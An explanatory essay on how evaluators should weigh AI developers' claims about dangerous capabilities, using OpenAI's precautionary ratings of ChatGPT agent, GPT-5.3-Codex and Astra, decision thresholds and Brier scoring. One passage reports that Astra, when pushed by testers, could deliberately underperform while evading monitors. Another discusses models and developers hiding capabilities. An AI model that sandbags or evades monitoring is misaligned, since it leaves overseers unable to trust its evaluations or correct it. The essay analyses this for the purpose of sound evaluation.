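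Waiting may also be better than acting now. Suppose a test will settle the claim in a month, and a share *w* of the harm would happen before then. An evaluator who gives the claim a 5% probability and waits loses 5*w* on average, plus a 5% chance of losing 2 to the precaution after the test. The total expected loss is 5*w* + 0.1, which is less than the 2 lost by acting now if *w* is below 38%.

A temporary precaution is often better than either. If holding the model back for the month causes a loss of 0.2 and prevents all the harm in that time, the expected total loss is only 0.3. The precaution is better than waiting without one whenever more than 4% of the harm would come in the first month.

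All this assumes that the test could change the decision. In the earlier example of ten failed break-ins, the failures had a likelihood ratio of 0.417 after the evaluator allowed for poor elicitation. That would lower a 5% probability to 2.1%, still above the 2% threshold. Successes would raise the probability, so the evaluator would take the precaution whatever the result and has no reason to wait for that test.

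### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, including "High" and the more serious "Critical". The company has several times applied a level's safeguards before it was sure that a model had reached that level.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, as having High capability in biology. This means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) admits that there was no "definitive evidence" that the agent could. The company reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could add up to crossing it. In tests, the agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the literature, against an average of 1.5 for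 OpenAI's o3. But outside experts found that it still gave wrong details that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said he couldn't be sure the model had the ability, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Those two statements are consistent. OpenAI later gave the same explanation for rating GPT-5's reasoning model High in biology.

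In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, which cover isolated hacking puzzles, consistent attacks on web applications, and full operations in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, but OpenAI considers this "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, partly because the simulated network has no defenders who might interrupt an attack.

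The new label suggests a bigger change in the evidence than at least two of those tests showed. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on the puzzles. On the web applications it scored 90% against its predecessor's 87%, and OpenAI had found the earlier model lacking in consistency. Under any rule with a threshold, a small change can switch the label. If the threshold is 20%, a rise from 19% to 21% is enough. An outsider should therefore update on the test results and give the new label little extra weight.

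When OpenAI says "we cannot rule it out" about an ability, it evidently means that a model has done well enough on particular tests. That is a stronger claim than the literal one, which is true of almost any model because a model can fail any number of tests and still have the ability. OpenAI hasn't published a probability, so the phrase could mean 5% or 60%.

### Astra from August to September

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model is Critical if, without human intervention or with only a high-level goal, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended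 target from start to finish. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown.

The precautions took a lot of computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, so Astra's rating doesn't explain the full burden.

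When the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a missed breach does 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, pausing is right whenever the probability of a breach is above 0.1%, so most pauses could turn out to be unnecessary even if the rule is good.

On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed Astra was Critical. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had a perfect score on a public exploit-writing benchmark, but it might have seen the benchmark's software flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, it also built a working attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and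 another that took full control of an operating system.

That is strong evidence of a dangerous ability but weaker evidence that it meets the literal definition, because the post describes one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" systems. The post also doesn't report how many attempts the attacks took or how much the experts helped. OpenAI could reasonably apply the Critical safeguards without settling those points, but an outsider would have to settle them to know whether the definition is met.

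The probability that Astra was Critical went up in September, yet OpenAI announced in the same post that it would release the model soon. This is coherent if the safeguards had improved enough. The expected harm of a release is *p*(1 − *e*)*H*, where *p* is the probability that the model is Critical, *e* is the share of the harm that safeguards prevent, and *H* is the harm a Critical model would do without them. Suppose *H* is 100, and that in August *p* was 50% and *e* was 40%. The expected harm was then 30. If *p* rose to 95% in September and *e* to 97%, the expected harm fell to about 3. A release with benefits worth 10 would therefore have been justified in September but not in August.

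The decision now depends mostly on *e*, another claim that outsiders may be unable to test, as AISI found with GPT-5.5. If the safeguards stop 80% of the harm instead of 97%, the remaining harm is 19 and the release is a mistake. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests that tried to get round the safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How a decision rule changes later claims

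Once people know how an evaluator will respond to a claim, they have a reason to change what they claim. Discussing Anthropic's marketing, Altman caricatured one version of this, according to Transformer, as a company announcing that it has built a bomb and then offering to sell a shelter for $100 million. His own company's warning about Astra four months later is open to the same suspicion.

In the earlier example, the benefit of a false claim ranged evenly from −4 to +6 units, so 60% of developers without a capable model made one. The announcement raised a 20% prior to 27%. Suppose a government agency acts on anything above 25%, and its response includes contracts worth 2 units to the developer that made the announcement. The benefit of a false claim now ranges from −2 to +8, and 80% of developers without a capable model make one. Even if every developer with a capable model announces,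 the likelihood ratio is only 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the posterior is 24%. The announcement no longer meets the agency's threshold, because the contracts have encouraged more false claims. Awarding the contracts only after an outside test confirms the claim would remove most of the problem.

Mohseni argues that halting every model that shows a dangerous capability gives capable systems a reason to hide what they can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. This shows that Astra can hide an ability when told to, but not that it would do so on its own.

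Developers can produce low scores too, by testing half-heartedly or training a model to refuse the test questions. OpenAI addresses refusals by counting them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A regulator could remove the incentive to skip a test by treating any untested model as if it had the capability. Developers could still run a bad test, so the regulator would also need evidence of good elicitation.

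A rule tied to a single measurement encourages laboratories to make progress that the measurement misses. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for laboratories to stay below a common capability limit until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But laboratories use different data, and training after the initial stage can make a model more capable without changing its measured perplexity. A laboratory could therefore obey the limit and still build a much stronger model, so Pachocki's essay recommends combining several measures.

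In November the company said it had begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. I think requiring safety cases is better than halting on capability alone, because hiding an ability no longer guarantees approval. But it rewards exaggerating the safeguards, so outside checks would be most useful there.

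### What to put in the report

An evaluator's report should let a reader who disagrees with one number change it and recalculate. The example below covers Astra and draws on what OpenAI had published by 1 September, but the probabilities, ratios and budget are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact proposition | Given one written instruction and no later human help, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in at least five well-defended, widely used systems, for under $50,000 each |
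| Version tested | Astra with the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, not the default product |
| Prior and its basis | 30%, from the trend in public models before August |
| Range of ratios | 1.5 to 3 for the August statement; 2 to 8 for the September evidence |
| Dependence | Both come from OpenAI and may rest on some of the same tests, so the September range is for what that evidence adds to the August statement |
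| Posterior | 56% to 91%, with 78% as the single best estimate |
| Not checked | Number of attempts, amount of expert guidance, performance on other systems |
| What would change it | Outside testers repeating the result on three more systems would raise it; logs showing that experts supplied the decisive steps would lower it |
| Decision | Keep the precautions, since the whole range is above the 2% threshold |

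The evaluator reads OpenAI's "many" as "at least five", and a reader who prefers 20 can see why the probability should be lower. The entry on what would change the conclusion is most useful when it includes a number. For example, logs with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 would lower the probability from 78% to 42%. The precautions would stay in place even at 42%, so anyone who wants them lifted would do better to argue about their cost or the size of the harm.

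The report also needs a dated record of corrections. OpenAI keeps one for Astra's system card. Six days after publication, it added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because the test had been misconfigured. The log entry doesn't give the old scores, which anyone who had relied on them would want to see.

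### Scoring past estimates

An evaluator who keeps such reports can later find out how good the estimates were. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For *N* claims, it is

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability the evaluator gave claim *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the claim turned out to be true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

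| Estimate | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | True | 0.01 |
| 60% | False | 0.36 |
| 20% | False | 0.04 |
| 5% | False | 0.0025 |

The average is 0.10. Someone who knew only that one claim in four would be true, and said 25% each time, would have scored 0.19.

Evaluators get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an evaluator believes a claim has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The evaluator has to report a single number, because the Brier score can't be calculated for a range such as 11% to 84%.

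The Brier score is a poor guide to small probabilities that matter a lot. Suppose 5 of 100 claims are true, and one evaluator gives each claim a 5% probability while another gives each 1%. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.0016. Now suppose each precaution means a loss of 2, and each true claim met without a precaution means a loss of 100. The first evaluator takes the precaution every time and loses 200 in total, while the second never does and loses 500. It therefore helps to add up the losses from evaluators' decisions as well as scoring their probabilities.

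Whether a claim came true doesn't show whether a single precaution was justified. If precautions are justified for claims with a 5% chance of being true, about 95 of every 100 will look unnecessary afterwards. OpenAI's caution over Astra in August would have been just as reasonable if the September tests had gone the other way.

### Claims that never resolve

Some claims will never be scored. For example, nobody will find out directly whether ChatGPT agent could have helped a novice make a biological weapon. Dropping such claims from the record makes an evaluator look better if the claims that resolve are the easy ones, and counting the unresolved claims as false rewards automatic scepticism.

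It is better to report unresolved claims separately and show how much they could change the score. Suppose six of ten claims resolve, with an average Brier score of 0.10, and the evaluator gave each of the other four 70%. Each of the four would score 0.09 if true and 0.49 if false. The average for all ten is therefore between 0.10 and 0.26, so the evaluator may have done very well, or slightly worse than someone who always said 50%, which would score 0.25.

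Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish two reasons an audit may be unable to settle a claim. The auditor may lack access, money or tools, in which case they can report what is missing and set a date to try again. Or the task may exist only as a test, so there is no ordinary use to compare it with. Waiting won't help in that case, so the evaluator should narrow the claim to what the test measured.

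Vague wording is a third obstacle, and the easiest to remove. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post criticizing that release, calls OpenAI's standard for High security so weak and vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". An auditor could check a narrower claim, such as that no single employee can copy the model's weights.

When a claim is too dangerous to test, an evaluator can forecast the result of a safer substitute test. In the biological case, that might be a trial of whether novices with the model's help can grow a harmless virus. The evaluator can then compute a Brier score for that forecast, but the original claim stays unresolved. A good record on substitutes is some reason to trust the evaluator's judgment about the original claim, but a weaker reason if the substitutes leave out the hardest steps.

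A precaution can prevent a claim from being resolved. If safeguards stop everyone from using a model to attack a power grid, a year without such an attack is almost equally likely whether or not the model could have done it, so it is no reason to lower the probability that the model has the capability or to remove the safeguards. The evaluator should still set a date to review the safeguards, because by then they may have become more burdensome, or defenders may have fixed the flaws that made the harm so large.
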